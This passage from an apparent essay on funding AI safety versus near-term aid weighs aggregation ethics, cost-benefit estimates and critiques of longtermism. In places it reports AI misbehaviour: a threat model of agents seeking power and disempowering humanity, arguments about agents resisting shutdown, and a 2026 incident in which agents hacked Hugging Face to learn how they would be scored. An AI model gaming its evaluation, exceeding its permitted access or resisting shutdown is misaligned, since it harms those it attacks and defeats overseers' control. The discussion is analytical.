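| Patients treated instead | 10 | 100,000 |
| Does a citizen's claim pass the Sacrifice Test? | No | Plausibly |

The research saves ten times as many lives on average whether we count one donation or all of them, so full aggregation always favours it. Under partial aggregation, the answer may depend on how many separate decisions are made. If 10,000 donors decide separately, each must treat patients, and nobody funds the research. A government spending the same total might be allowed to fund the research, even though the citizens and the patients have the same amount at stake in both cases.

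A reader of the Rethink Priorities essay made a similar point with real charities. Giving $100,000 to malaria prevention might almost eliminate a 1% risk of death for some unusually vulnerable person, while the same sum would fund at most a couple of AI safety researchers for a year. Giving $100 million to malaria prevention would mainly reach more people, so each recipient's risk would still fall by about one percentage point. The reader thought many people worried about AI would expect $100 million a year for AI safety to cut everyone's risk by more than that. Fischer replied that he was pessimistic about reducing AI risk, so he expected the comparison to favour the Against Malaria Foundation.

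#### The case for judging each donation

Arthur controls only his own money. If he treats the patients, the other donors can still fund research, and the citizens will be only slightly less safe. A patient could fairly tell him that his money would save her life, but would do almost nothing for anyone if he gave it to research.

Frick's "decomposition test", as a commenter on the essay summarises it, supports a similar approach. It requires each action in a procedure to be justifiable when someone performs it, so a large number of unjustified grants can't add up to a justified programme. The commenter objected that the test could forbid the first step of a procedure that was in everyone's interest from the start.

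#### The case for judging the programme

Scanlon's contractualism tests general principles rather than isolated acts. If every donor followed the principle "treat an identified patient whenever your own gift would reduce a shared risk only slightly", nobody would address the shared risk. Each citizen could object that this principle leaves them with an extra 1% chance of dying. The 100,000 patients could object to the opposite principle, and each would have more to lose, but the citizens' objection would still be large enough to need an answer.

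Greaves and MacAskill use a similar argument against views that ignore small benefits. One voter, one soldier in the Second World War or one person cutting their carbon emissions does very little for any particular individual, yet at least some of these people have a duty to act. Heikkinen replies that partial aggregation ignores small benefits only when something far more serious is at stake. For example, you may have a duty to vote, but not if you would have to leave someone to die on the way to the polling station.

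Heikkinen adds that these are examples of a separate problem, collective harm, in which people together cause or fail to prevent a great harm although no single act seems to make a difference. This problem also arises for views that allow full aggregation. That is true if a single act makes no difference, but each donation in the table reduces each citizen's risk by one in a million, which can be counted under full aggregation. Only defenders of limited aggregation have to explain why 10,000 such reductions should count for nothing when donors make them separately.

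#### What people would agree to in advance

Moreno shows how people who reject aggregation could still agree to a policy that saves the greater number. Before anyone knows who will need help, each person is more likely to end up in the larger group, so the policy improves everyone's chances of being saved.

Suppose Arthur's ten patients came from the same country and nobody yet knew who would fall ill. Each citizen would have about a 1-in-10-million chance of being one of them, so a promise to pay for treatment would cut each person's risk of death by that much. A promise to fund the research would cut it by 5 in 10 million, so every citizen would be safer with that promise.

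This is a good argument for a government that sets its safety and health budgets in advance. It is weaker for Arthur, because his patients already know they are ill, and Moreno requires real uncertainty rather than an imagined veil of ignorance. She also doesn't think it can justify spending on distant generations, because people alive today know they would be the ones to lose, and people not yet born can't take part in the agreement.

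The answer therefore depends partly on who is deciding. A government or large funder that controls a whole programme should judge the programme as a whole, because judging each small grant separately would let it ignore their combined effect. A small donor can also cite the whole programme's effect, but only if other donors will pay for the rest. If only 100 of the 10,000 donors give, the risk falls by 1 in 10,000, and a donor who tells the patients it will fall by 1 in 100 is misleading them.

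### Near-term protections spread their benefits thinly too

Suppose the foundation spent its $10 million on auditing hiring software that a million people use each year to apply for jobs. If the audits cut each applicant's chance of a wrongful rejection from 1% to 0.9%, 1,000 fewer people would lose a job they should have got. Each applicant would gain only a 1-in-1,000 chance of avoiding that loss.

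An applicant could not justifiably refuse to save a legal-aid client from losing her home merely to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of missing out on a job. On the ex ante view, the applicants' claims are therefore irrelevant to hers, and the foundation should help her even though the audits would help 1,000 people.

The ex post view favors audits more if the errors are independent. The foundation could then be practically certain that hundreds of people would keep their jobs, and a lost job is much closer in seriousness to a lost home than a 1-in-1,000 risk is. But widely used software can produce correlated errors. If the audits had a 1% chance of finding a single flaw that would wrongly reject 100,000 applicants, they would again help 1,000 people on average, but there would be a 99% chance that they helped nobody, as with Moreno's ship.

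Even when risks are independent, a small enough gift fails the test of expecting to help someone. If the $10 million comes from 10,000 gifts of $1,000, each gift prevents a tenth of a wrongful rejection on average, so each donor has about a 10% chance of helping anyone. It would be strange to reject each gift for that reason while approving the audits as a whole. Anyone who defends the audits by their combined effect must accept the same defense of safety research.

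Individual legal aid does much better, because a client has a high chance of gaining a great deal. Helping particular people in serious trouble has this advantage whether or not AI caused the trouble. Rethink Priorities considers whether claims of justice should still come first, and imagines that Bill has maliciously broken Ann's window and can either repair it or save Carl, a stranger, from a slow and agonising death. Bill owes Ann a repair, but he should save Carl. By the same reasoning, a client's claim to $7,000 in wrongly withheld benefits would not outweigh a dying patient's claim to treatment, even if the foundation itself owed the client the money. If the foundation could give to any cause and compared people one at a time, it would probably give its $10 million to neither applicant and look for people like Arthur's patients.

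## Is frontier safety research worth its cost to people now alive?

When governments set safety rules, they usually add up many small reductions in risk and put a monetary value on the total, rather than comparing people one at a time. Frontier safety research might therefore pass a government's test even if it loses a person-by-person comparison with Arthur's patients, and even without counting benefits to future generations.

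The value of a statistical life is based on how much people will pay to reduce small risks of death. Economists estimate it from what people spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets, or from the extra wages for dangerous jobs. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $13 million to prevent an average of one death. The figure does not measure what anyone would accept in return for certain death.

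Take a $1 billion programme that protects 330 million Americans, at $13 million per statistical life:

- To break even, it must prevent $1 billion ÷ $13 million, or about 77 deaths.
- Spread over 330 million people, that is a cut of about 1 in 4.3 million in each person's risk of death.

Each person pays about $3 and gets about $3 worth of safety. Curran thought a gain twice as large was too small to count against a dying patient's claim. Her objection to adding up tiny gains is weaker when the people who gain are the ones who pay, but it applies again if the $1 billion would otherwise have treated dying patients.

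### The case that leaves out future generations

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use this method to argue that the American government should spend far more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the risks, they rely mainly on Toby Ord, who put the chance over a century at 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Their calculation runs as follows:

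1. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17% a century. At a constant rate, that is 1.85% a decade.
2. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of at most 9 billion people gives each person at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying. An American's risk over the decade is therefore about 1%, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.
3. A package of preventive measures would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They assume that it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average.
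4. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

About $517 billion of that benefit goes to Americans alive today, so the package is worth its cost even if nobody else is counted. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions cautious. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, cutting the risk by 0.5 percentage points would bring benefits of more than 20 times the cost.

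However, AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package. Most of the rest would go to preventing pandemics, which has much better evidence behind it. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so their starting risk of 1% a year can be estimated from past events, while AI disasters have no comparable record.

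The AI part must therefore justify its cost by itself. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, $10 billion breaks even if it has a 1-in-65,000 chance of averting a global catastrophe during the decade. If Ord's 10% estimate is right, that means removing about 0.15% of the decade's AI risk. That seems modest, but Shulman and Thornley support the size of the effect only with a judgement about the package as a whole. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit our evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them.

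They also wrote that the world spent less than $100 million a year on catastrophic risks from AI. Coefficient's commitment to Resolution alone exceeds that, so some of the cheapest opportunities may no longer be available.

### Why democratic governments can't use the longtermist argument

Shulman and Thornley give two reasons why an elected government cannot base its policy on the value of future generations' existence. Many voters don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if those generations never lived. Such a policy would also be too demanding, because the government would have to make almost any sacrifice for a tiny cut in existential risk. It might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from dangerous research, build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, and cut pensions and medical care to cover the bill. Voters would soon withdraw their support.

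They think such a government would gain little extra safety anyway, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and later ones remove less risk once those are in place. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak destroys civilisation. The combined risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of an outbreak reduce the combined risk by half a percentage point. But if a monitoring network has already halved the chance that an outbreak destroys civilisation, the same laboratories reduce it by only a quarter of a point.

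Longtermists could still persuade voters to pay for projects that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such projects. Public opinion on this seems open to change. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, a prompt to think about long-term consequences raised the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad from 23% to 50%.

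### How much would a selfish society spend?

The economist Charles Jones also starts with the pandemic in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of them. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous, so Jones asks how much people who cared only about themselves would pay to reduce that danger.

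In his model, people spend ten years dividing their income between consumption and safety. At the end of that time AI either kills everyone or does not, and the survivors enjoy the rest of their lives. More spending lowers the risk, though each further dollar does less. People have found the best split when another dollar of safety is worth exactly as much to them as another dollar of consumption. That condition gives a simple formula:

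share spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01. He assumes the risk is 1% and values an average American's remaining life at $10 million, about 180 times yearly consumption per person. Multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life (0.01 × 0.01 × 180) gives 0.018, so people would spend about 1.8% of GDP.

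The full model lets effectiveness change as spending grows. In its baseline, the starting risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Only the last row of this table gives any weight to future people.

| Assumption changed | Best spending on safety, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
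| Starting risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count as much as one more population of today's size | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions and no weight on future people. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. In 33.1%, it was zero, because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. When he let the starting risk range up to 10% instead of 2%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs where the best amount was zero fell to 12.8%.

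These percentages look too high on Jones's own assumptions. American GDP is about $85,000 per person. In the baseline, spending all of it for a year would cut each person's risk by 0.25 percentage points, worth $25,000 at $10 million per life. The first dollars return more than the average dollar, but still only about 40 cents each. In the March 2025 draft, Jones seems to count the benefit of ten years of spending against the cost of one. If so, a selfish society would spend nothing in the baseline, and safety spending would be worthwhile only above a starting risk of about 2.5%. At 5%, the first dollars would return about $2 each, and a very large budget would still make sense.

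### The two numbers that decide the answer

Both calculations depend on how likely a catastrophe is and how much of that risk the money removes. This table shows the benefit to 330 million Americans per dollar spent on a $1 billion programme, assuming that each life is valued at $13 million, the catastrophe would kill everyone, and future benefits are not discounted.

| Chance of catastrophe | $1 billion removes 1% of the risk | Removes 0.1% | Removes 0.01% | Removes 0.001% |
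|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4,290 | $429 | $43 | $4.30 |
| 1% | $429 | $43 | $4.30 | $0.43 |
| 0.1% | $43 | $4.30 | $0.43 | $0.04 |
| 0.01% | $4.30 | $0.43 | $0.04 | Under $0.01 |

Anything that returns more than $1 per dollar of cost passes a government's cost-benefit test. In the earlier examples, legal aid returned 98 cents and the bank rule returned $2. But $7,000 matters more to someone who has lost their benefits than to an average taxpayer.

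People disagree even more about how much risk the money would remove than about how large the risk is. Greaves and MacAskill guessed that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk from AI. In Jones's baseline, the first $1 billion removes about 0.0012%, some 800 times less. Greaves and MacAskill's programme therefore passes the test easily while Jones's fails, even though they assume a much lower risk than he does. Jones's curve probably understates the effect of the first few billion dollars, because he fitted it to sums as large as a year's GDP. Neither guess is based on a measurement of how much past safety research has reduced the risk.

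A foundation that can give anywhere in the world faces a harder test than a government does. At $4,000 per life, $1 billion spent on bed nets saves 250,000 people. To save as many of the 8 billion people now alive, the same spending on safety research would have to cut everyone's risk by about 1 in 32,000. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, it cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000 and saves 80,000 living people on average, about a third as many as the nets. Their case for funding AI safety over bed nets therefore depends on counting future generations, unless the risk is higher than the 0.1% they assumed.

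Many experts think frontier safety research is worth its cost to people now alive. In a 2024 paper that Jones cites, Katja Grace and colleagues reported a survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the averages were above 10%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods.

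These numbers are weak evidence. Shulman and Thornley note that in an earlier survey, researchers' answers changed implausibly with small changes in wording. Nobody can check such forecasts against past extinctions either. Still, doubt about the forecasts isn't enough to justify using the figures in the bottom rows of the table. Someone who thinks 5% and 0.05% are equally likely to be right should use their average, about 2.5%.

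#### Thorstad's criticism of the power-seeking argument

High estimates of existential risk from AI often rest on the fear that AI systems will seek power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who put the risk from such systems at more than 10% by 2070, argued that people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. He also argued that making agents that share human aims will be much harder than making ones that merely look useful. In his argument, some agents will then seek power over people, and eventually they will permanently disempower humanity.

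In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad accepts that power helps with many goals but denies that this is enough to show that AI agents would disempower humanity. Money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument needs the much stronger claim that a wide range of AI agents would want power badly enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

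One defence of that claim is that training can go wrong. In one experiment, an agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples mostly involve very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

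Another defence is a proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in a simple model, more of the possible goals favour keeping options open than favour shutting down, since an agent that shuts down has no further choices. Thorstad answers that we can infer little from the number of possible goals about which ones training will produce. A passer-by could rob, blackmail or murder an old woman instead of helping her across the street, but the number of possible crimes doesn't make a crime likely.

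He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. By the same count, most goals would then favour going to Dreamland, so developers could remove the danger by telling agents about it. If a clever agent would see through this trick, the count already did not reliably predict its behaviour.

Thorstad's reply to the mathematical argument is stronger than his use of GPT-4o as evidence. A model can explain why an act is wrong and still do it, and he acknowledges that a system with dangerous goals would have reason to hide them. His criticism gives a funder good reason to use a lower figure than Carlsmith's, but he offers no probability of his own, and showing that an argument for a 10% risk is incomplete doesn't show that the risk is 0.1%. His criticism also doesn't cover people who use AI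 to make weapons or seize power.

#### What the 2026 incidents add

The break-in at Hugging Face weakens one of Thorstad's replies, because the agents were far more capable than the key collector. They could presumably have explained why hacking a company was wrong, and hundreds of them did it anyway. But the investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score their exercises. Breaking rules to get a better score shows that training can go badly wrong in advanced systems, but not that such systems aim to rule people or could keep control if they tried.

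How much the incident should change an estimate of the risk depends on how much more likely it was if the danger is real. Suppose someone had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, and thinks such a break-in was three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. They should raise their estimate to about 3%. If they think it was equally likely in both, their estimate should stay at 1%.

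The incidents are even less informative about what research money achieves. Even if OpenAI is right that its improved monitoring would have caught the break-in early, a donor can't infer from that how much risk the next $10 million would remove.

### Living people may also gain from faster AI

Advanced AI might also prevent many future deaths from disease, ageing and other causes, which now kill about 170,000 people every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who already exist and compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it.

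His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it at once would raise life expectancy if the risk of extinction were below about 97%, since (1 − risk) × 1,400 would then be more than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

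A gamble that yields 1,400 years on average can still be a very bad one. Bostrom accepts that few people would take a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and his later models allow for such caution. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) shows how much attitudes to risk matter. If AI brought only faster economic growth, people with a high tolerance for risk would accept a 33% chance that it killed everyone, but more cautious people would accept 2% or less. If AI also halved death rates, even the cautious would accept about 25%.

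Waiting can make the launch safer, but some people will die in the meantime. The tables in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the delay that maximises life expectancy:

| Yearly fall in the risk from safety work | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
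| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk at launch is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of one in 40. But if people have 40 years of life left on average, about one in 40 dies during that year. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the best delay is short.

The calculation behind these delays leaves out much that living people care about, including whether their grandchildren will ever be born. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, and feared that people would quote it as a general case for speed. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of ethics and would not endorse it as the whole. Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before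 he is 65, objects more bluntly in *Full speed ahead*, calling the push for faster AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Living people also differ in how much they would benefit from speed. Someone who is old, seriously ill or very poor has less to lose from an early launch and may not survive a long delay, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait. A policy that gave extra weight to the worst-off could therefore favour launching sooner, though only if they would receive the new treatments.

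Safety research can still be a good buy even if a long delay is not, because faster progress on safety can shorten the best delay. If the risk started at 50% and better research halved it each year instead of cutting it by a tenth, the best delay would drop from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch would drop from about 19% to 3%. Living people would get the benefits sooner and more safely. The more they stand to gain from superintelligence, the more that research is worth to them, and the more they lose from a long pause.

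Bostrom expects safety to progress fastest just after developers have a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then test that system directly. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. The deception team's work would be most useful during that pause, provided the company was willing to postpone the launch if its model failed the tests.

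## Who speaks for future generations, and can the appeal to them be abused?

A company that pauses an AI launch makes living people wait for new treatments. If it pauses partly for the sake of people who will be born in 2300, nobody can ask those future people whether they approve. Someone has to guess what they would want, and critics of longtermism fear that whoever guesses will choose the answer that suits them. This worry is political, so longtermists would have to answer it even if every calculation in the earlier sections were correct.

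### Nobody can ask the people concerned

Future generations cannot remove the people who speak for them, so a representative who gets their wishes wrong faces no consequences. By contrast, a legal-aid client can sack her lawyer, and trade union members can vote out a leader who misrepresents them.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that existential risk research already has this problem, because researchers often speak for humanity as a whole while most people don't share the beliefs behind the field's dominant approach. They call this approach techno-utopian. It treats an existential catastrophe as the loss of a vast amount of value, and its idea of value comes from utilitarianism, longtermism and transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind).

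The choice of definition affects which futures count as catastrophes. Suppose ten billion contented people decide in 2300 never to settle other planets or alter their bodies, and their descendants never change their minds. Someone who measures the future by its potential might call that a catastrophe, though the ten billion might disagree. The philosopher Alice Crary points to Ord's claim that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may … squander our legacy" (Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*).

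Only a few people helped decide that AI safety should get so much philanthropic money. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (2025) describes how Open Philanthropy made the subject a priority after informal discussions with researchers and investors who had already warned about it. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky had concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the question than Bostrom or the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Consulting such people was a reasonable way to start on a new subject, but people who devote their careers to a danger usually believe it is serious, so talking to them could not show how many other informed people disagreed.

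Leaving future people without a representative also has drawbacks. Schmidt and Barrett point out that future people can't take part in politics or markets. Between 20% and 35% of the carbon dioxide we emit today can stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years, but people who will live in the year 4000 can't vote on today's emissions. If no one speaks for future people, only living people will have a say in policies that affect both.

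How far we should trust someone who speaks for future people depends on what they claim. We know almost nothing about the politics or tastes of people in 2300, but we can be fairly sure they won't want poisoned water or a ruler nobody can remove. The deception team can defend much of its work by appealing only to interests like these. A donor who says future people would want there to be trillions more of them relies on much more guesswork.

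Some present victims, such as a woman who never learns that she appears in a deepfake, can't correct their representatives either. But other victims can speak about what happened to them. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, want ethicists to work in partnership with the communities that experience AI's harms, which isn't possible with people who haven't been born yet.

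### Can large enough numbers justify anything?

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, warned that thinking in terms of existential risk can shrink current problems "to almost nothing, while justifying almost anything" that helps humanity survive long enough to leave Earth. *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (2022), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, makes a similar case and quotes him.

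The arithmetic supports his worry. If there will be 10¹⁴ future people, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves an expected 100 million lives. A government that killed 50 million people to achieve that cut would be justified if only the total number of lives mattered. If there will be 10²⁴ future people, a cut of one in 100 trillion would save more expected lives than there are people alive today. Nobody could measure a change that small, so a leader could claim to have made one and never be proved wrong.

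Most longtermists reject such policies. Greaves and MacAskill's argument concerns spending money that could go to any cause, which need not involve killing or stealing. Crary accepts that many longtermists oppose violence but finds "frighteningly few safeguards" in their reasoning. Crary's later talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026), cites Yudkowsky's proposal that the United States should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, even at the risk of nuclear war. The proposal is alarming, but it is a poor example of an appeal to future generations, because Yudkowsky's reason was that AI would kill everyone now alive.

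Rights could supply the missing safeguard. In AlgorithmWatch's position paper, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp contrast longtermist calculations with theories in which benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. A longtermist can accept that limit and still give the far future great weight within it. But the limit may not be absolute. Schmidt and Barrett note that even the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick allowed that preventing "catastrophic moral horrors" might override people's freedom and property rights.

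Extreme measures can also defeat their own purpose. Bostrom has asked whether preventing cheap weapons of mass destruction might one day require surveillance of everybody. But a state that could watch everybody might be impossible to remove, which is among the outcomes longtermists most want to prevent.

#### Hupfer's objection

Donors don't violate the legal-aid client's rights by funding someone else, but Hupfer argues in *Bednets versus Rocket Ships* that people like the client could still suffer serious harm. One grant to the far future may harm nobody, but donors who always choose the far future will systematically neglect people who need help now, especially in poor countries. Hupfer calls this the Far-Future Priority Objection. Using the invented figures from the start, a foundation that turned down legal aid ten years in a row would leave about 18,000 people with serious losses it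 could have prevented.

Hupfer compares this to a law that does not mention a minority but gradually moves resources from that minority to a neighbouring group. After ten years the minority is much worse off, and we could reasonably say the law has seriously harmed it, although no single decision did.

Longtermists might answer that they accept a ban on causing serious harm in the near term. Hupfer thinks this leaves them with two bad choices. If the ban is absolute, repeatedly putting the future first is wrong and longtermism fails. If high enough stakes can override the ban, they always will, because trillions of lives are always at stake.

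Her analogy fits a government better than a private foundation, because citizens have a claim to a fair share of public money, while the legal-aid client has no similar claim on this $10 million. A longtermist could also accept a duty to people alive today that doesn't shrink whenever someone raises the estimate of future lives. Such a duty is hard to reconcile with strong longtermism but fits easily with the weaker view that the far future is one key priority among several. Crary notes that MacAskill defends the weaker view in his popular writing and the stronger one in academic work, so it matters which one a funder relies on.

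A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *carnegie council misunderstands longtermism*, objects that its author has never heard an effective altruist argue for disregarding present problems. Effective altruists may not argue for this, but Hupfer asks whether their theory gives them a reason not to disregard those problems.

Falling returns are one such reason. Carnegie Council imagines governments devoting a quarter of all human resources to asteroid defence and calls the idea absurd. A longtermist can agree, because once astronomers have found the dangerous asteroids, another billion dollars makes people little safer. But with 10²⁴ future lives in the calculation, returns would have to fall very far before this argument protected spending on present people.

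### Who pays for the argument, and who profits from it?

In their Carnegie Council essay, Kaspersen and Wallach ask readers to imagine a billionaire who has invested in a technology that could harm people soon and wipe out humanity later. He fears that governments will regulate the early harms, so he pays to promote philosophers who worry about extinction. The public then assumes that somebody is dealing with the big threat and becomes more tolerant of the smaller ones. Kaspersen and Wallach accept that the philosophers mean well, but think wealthy people can use a sincere argument for their own ends.

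Loi and colleagues explain why extinction is a convenient risk for an AI company to discuss. The company's profits are safe as long as AI stays under control, and they would no longer matter if it killed everyone. But a rule against biased hiring software would cost the company money next year.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader accusation. They trace the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, to a family of beliefs with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the people building AGI use the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to evade accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups.

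None of this refutes the case for safety research. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed the statistics of correlation while promoting eugenics, and correlation is still a sound method. A drug company's financial stake in a trial doesn't show that the drug fails, but it is a good reason for someone else to check the results. There is the same reason to check the case for AI safety research, since some of its main funders have held shares in Anthropic.

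It helps to check whether the appeal to future generations ever hurts its funders. Loi and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that long-term risks had no near-term financial consequences for the companies. That is less true now, since OpenAI has lost money and time over the Hugging Face break-in. Safety concerns can therefore hurt a company's profits, although they may still help it avoid other rules.

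The critics also tend to combine two appeals to the future that support opposite policies. One is that AI will bring such a wonderful future that we should tolerate the harm it does today. The other is that AI might destroy the future, so companies should slow down. Crary distinguishes "accelerationists" from "doomers" but thinks even the doomers treat building AGI as more important than justice. Her charge is fair against a company that uses future benefits to excuse present harm, but much weaker against the deception team, whose findings could give a company or regulator a reason to delay a launch.

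Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, rather than a machine that does everything. Many people who fear losing control of AI would welcome that, whatever they think of the rest of Gebru and Torres's argument.

#### Philanthropy and democratic control

Crary objects to large private foundations, whether or not they have a conflict of interest, because they shape public life without answering to voters and because tax relief means that the public pays part of the cost. If a donor can deduct a $10 million gift in full and pays tax at 35%, the gift saves her $3.5 million in tax, which voters might have spent on something else.

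This objection applies equally to a tax-deductible gift to legal aid or to the $500 million from Humanity AI. It supports more public control of philanthropy, but it is not a reason to favor near-term protections over safety research.

Influence over lawmakers is a more specific concern. Loi and colleagues describe an Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's AI policy work. The placement shows that the funder had access, but not that it changed what Heinrich did. Legislators could reasonably require disclosure of such arrangements, whatever cause the funder supports.

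### Does concern for the far future make injustice look minor?

Jecker and colleagues worry that biased algorithms seem trivial compared with the end of humanity. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that alarming headlines don't have this effect on the public, but they don't address Crary's objection to the method of adding up well-being. She argues that people can't recognise some injustices without knowing the history of the institutions that cause them, and that a calculation of total well-being leaves this history out.

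The Dutch childcare benefits affair illustrates her point. A calculation could include the money, homes and jobs that parents lost, but it would more easily miss that the tax authority had treated foreign nationality as a sign of fraud. That wronged even people whose files officials checked and cleared.

Crary's most troubling example is from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. Beckstead argued that saving lives in rich countries was substantially more important for humanity's future than saving lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries were generally more innovative and productive. He later added a note denying that their lives were intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally give priority to worse-off countries. Crary replies that Beckstead has not disavowed the reasoning.

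Beckstead's reasoning shows how easily a focus on distant effects can make existing inequality a reason for more inequality. A country that colonisers plundered may be less productive today, and by this reasoning its people would get less help as a result. Longtermists can reject this conclusion by requiring equal concern for everyone who needs rescue, but they can't derive that requirement from the calculation of distant effects.

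Climate change raises a similar problem. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021) reports Tallinn's view that climate change is not an existential risk except in a runaway scenario. Even if he is right, that would be a bad reason to neglect it, because climate change can kill a great many people without killing everyone. Crary adds that the deaths and losses fall mostly on racialised and Indigenous peoples, who are vulnerable because of past injustice.

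Some of these harms might matter even to someone who cares only about extinction. Loi and colleagues suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy, and that weaker democracies would cooperate less and might then fail to deal with an existential threat. They suspect that longtermists neglect such chains of events because they are harder to model than an AI takeover, though they say this needs research.

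Crary goes further and says that no calculation of consequences can deal with structural injustice. That seems too strong, because a utilitarian can read history, listen to the Dutch parents and conclude that changing the law would do more good than compensating each family. A permanent AI dictatorship would also be a structural injustice, and preventing one is a central longtermist aim.

Her argument also depends partly on the danger from AI being remote. In April 2026 she said it was unclear why anyone should expect language models to become "agentic", by which she meant able to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. Three months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They caused damage even if they were not agents in her sense.

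### Could an institution plan for the far future and still be just?

Schmidt and Barrett examine what they call institutional longtermism, the view that we should often give significant weight to very long-term effects when we evaluate institutions. This view seems to conflict with several political values, which Schmidt and Barrett consider one by one. Greaves and MacAskill's appeal to high stakes would instead override them all at once.

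Justice concerns what particular people are due, while longtermists usually argue from the total good, which is not owed to anyone in particular. Some policies serve both. Preventing a pandemic, for example, protects the disadvantaged people who would suffer most from it. Governments might also have a general duty to promote justice wherever and whenever people live. But human extinction would completely fulfil a duty to prevent injustice, while a duty to increase the total amount of justice seems to require a larger population. Schmidt and Barrett think justice and longtermism may still conflict over extinction, because it is hard to say who suffers an injustice if no one is born.

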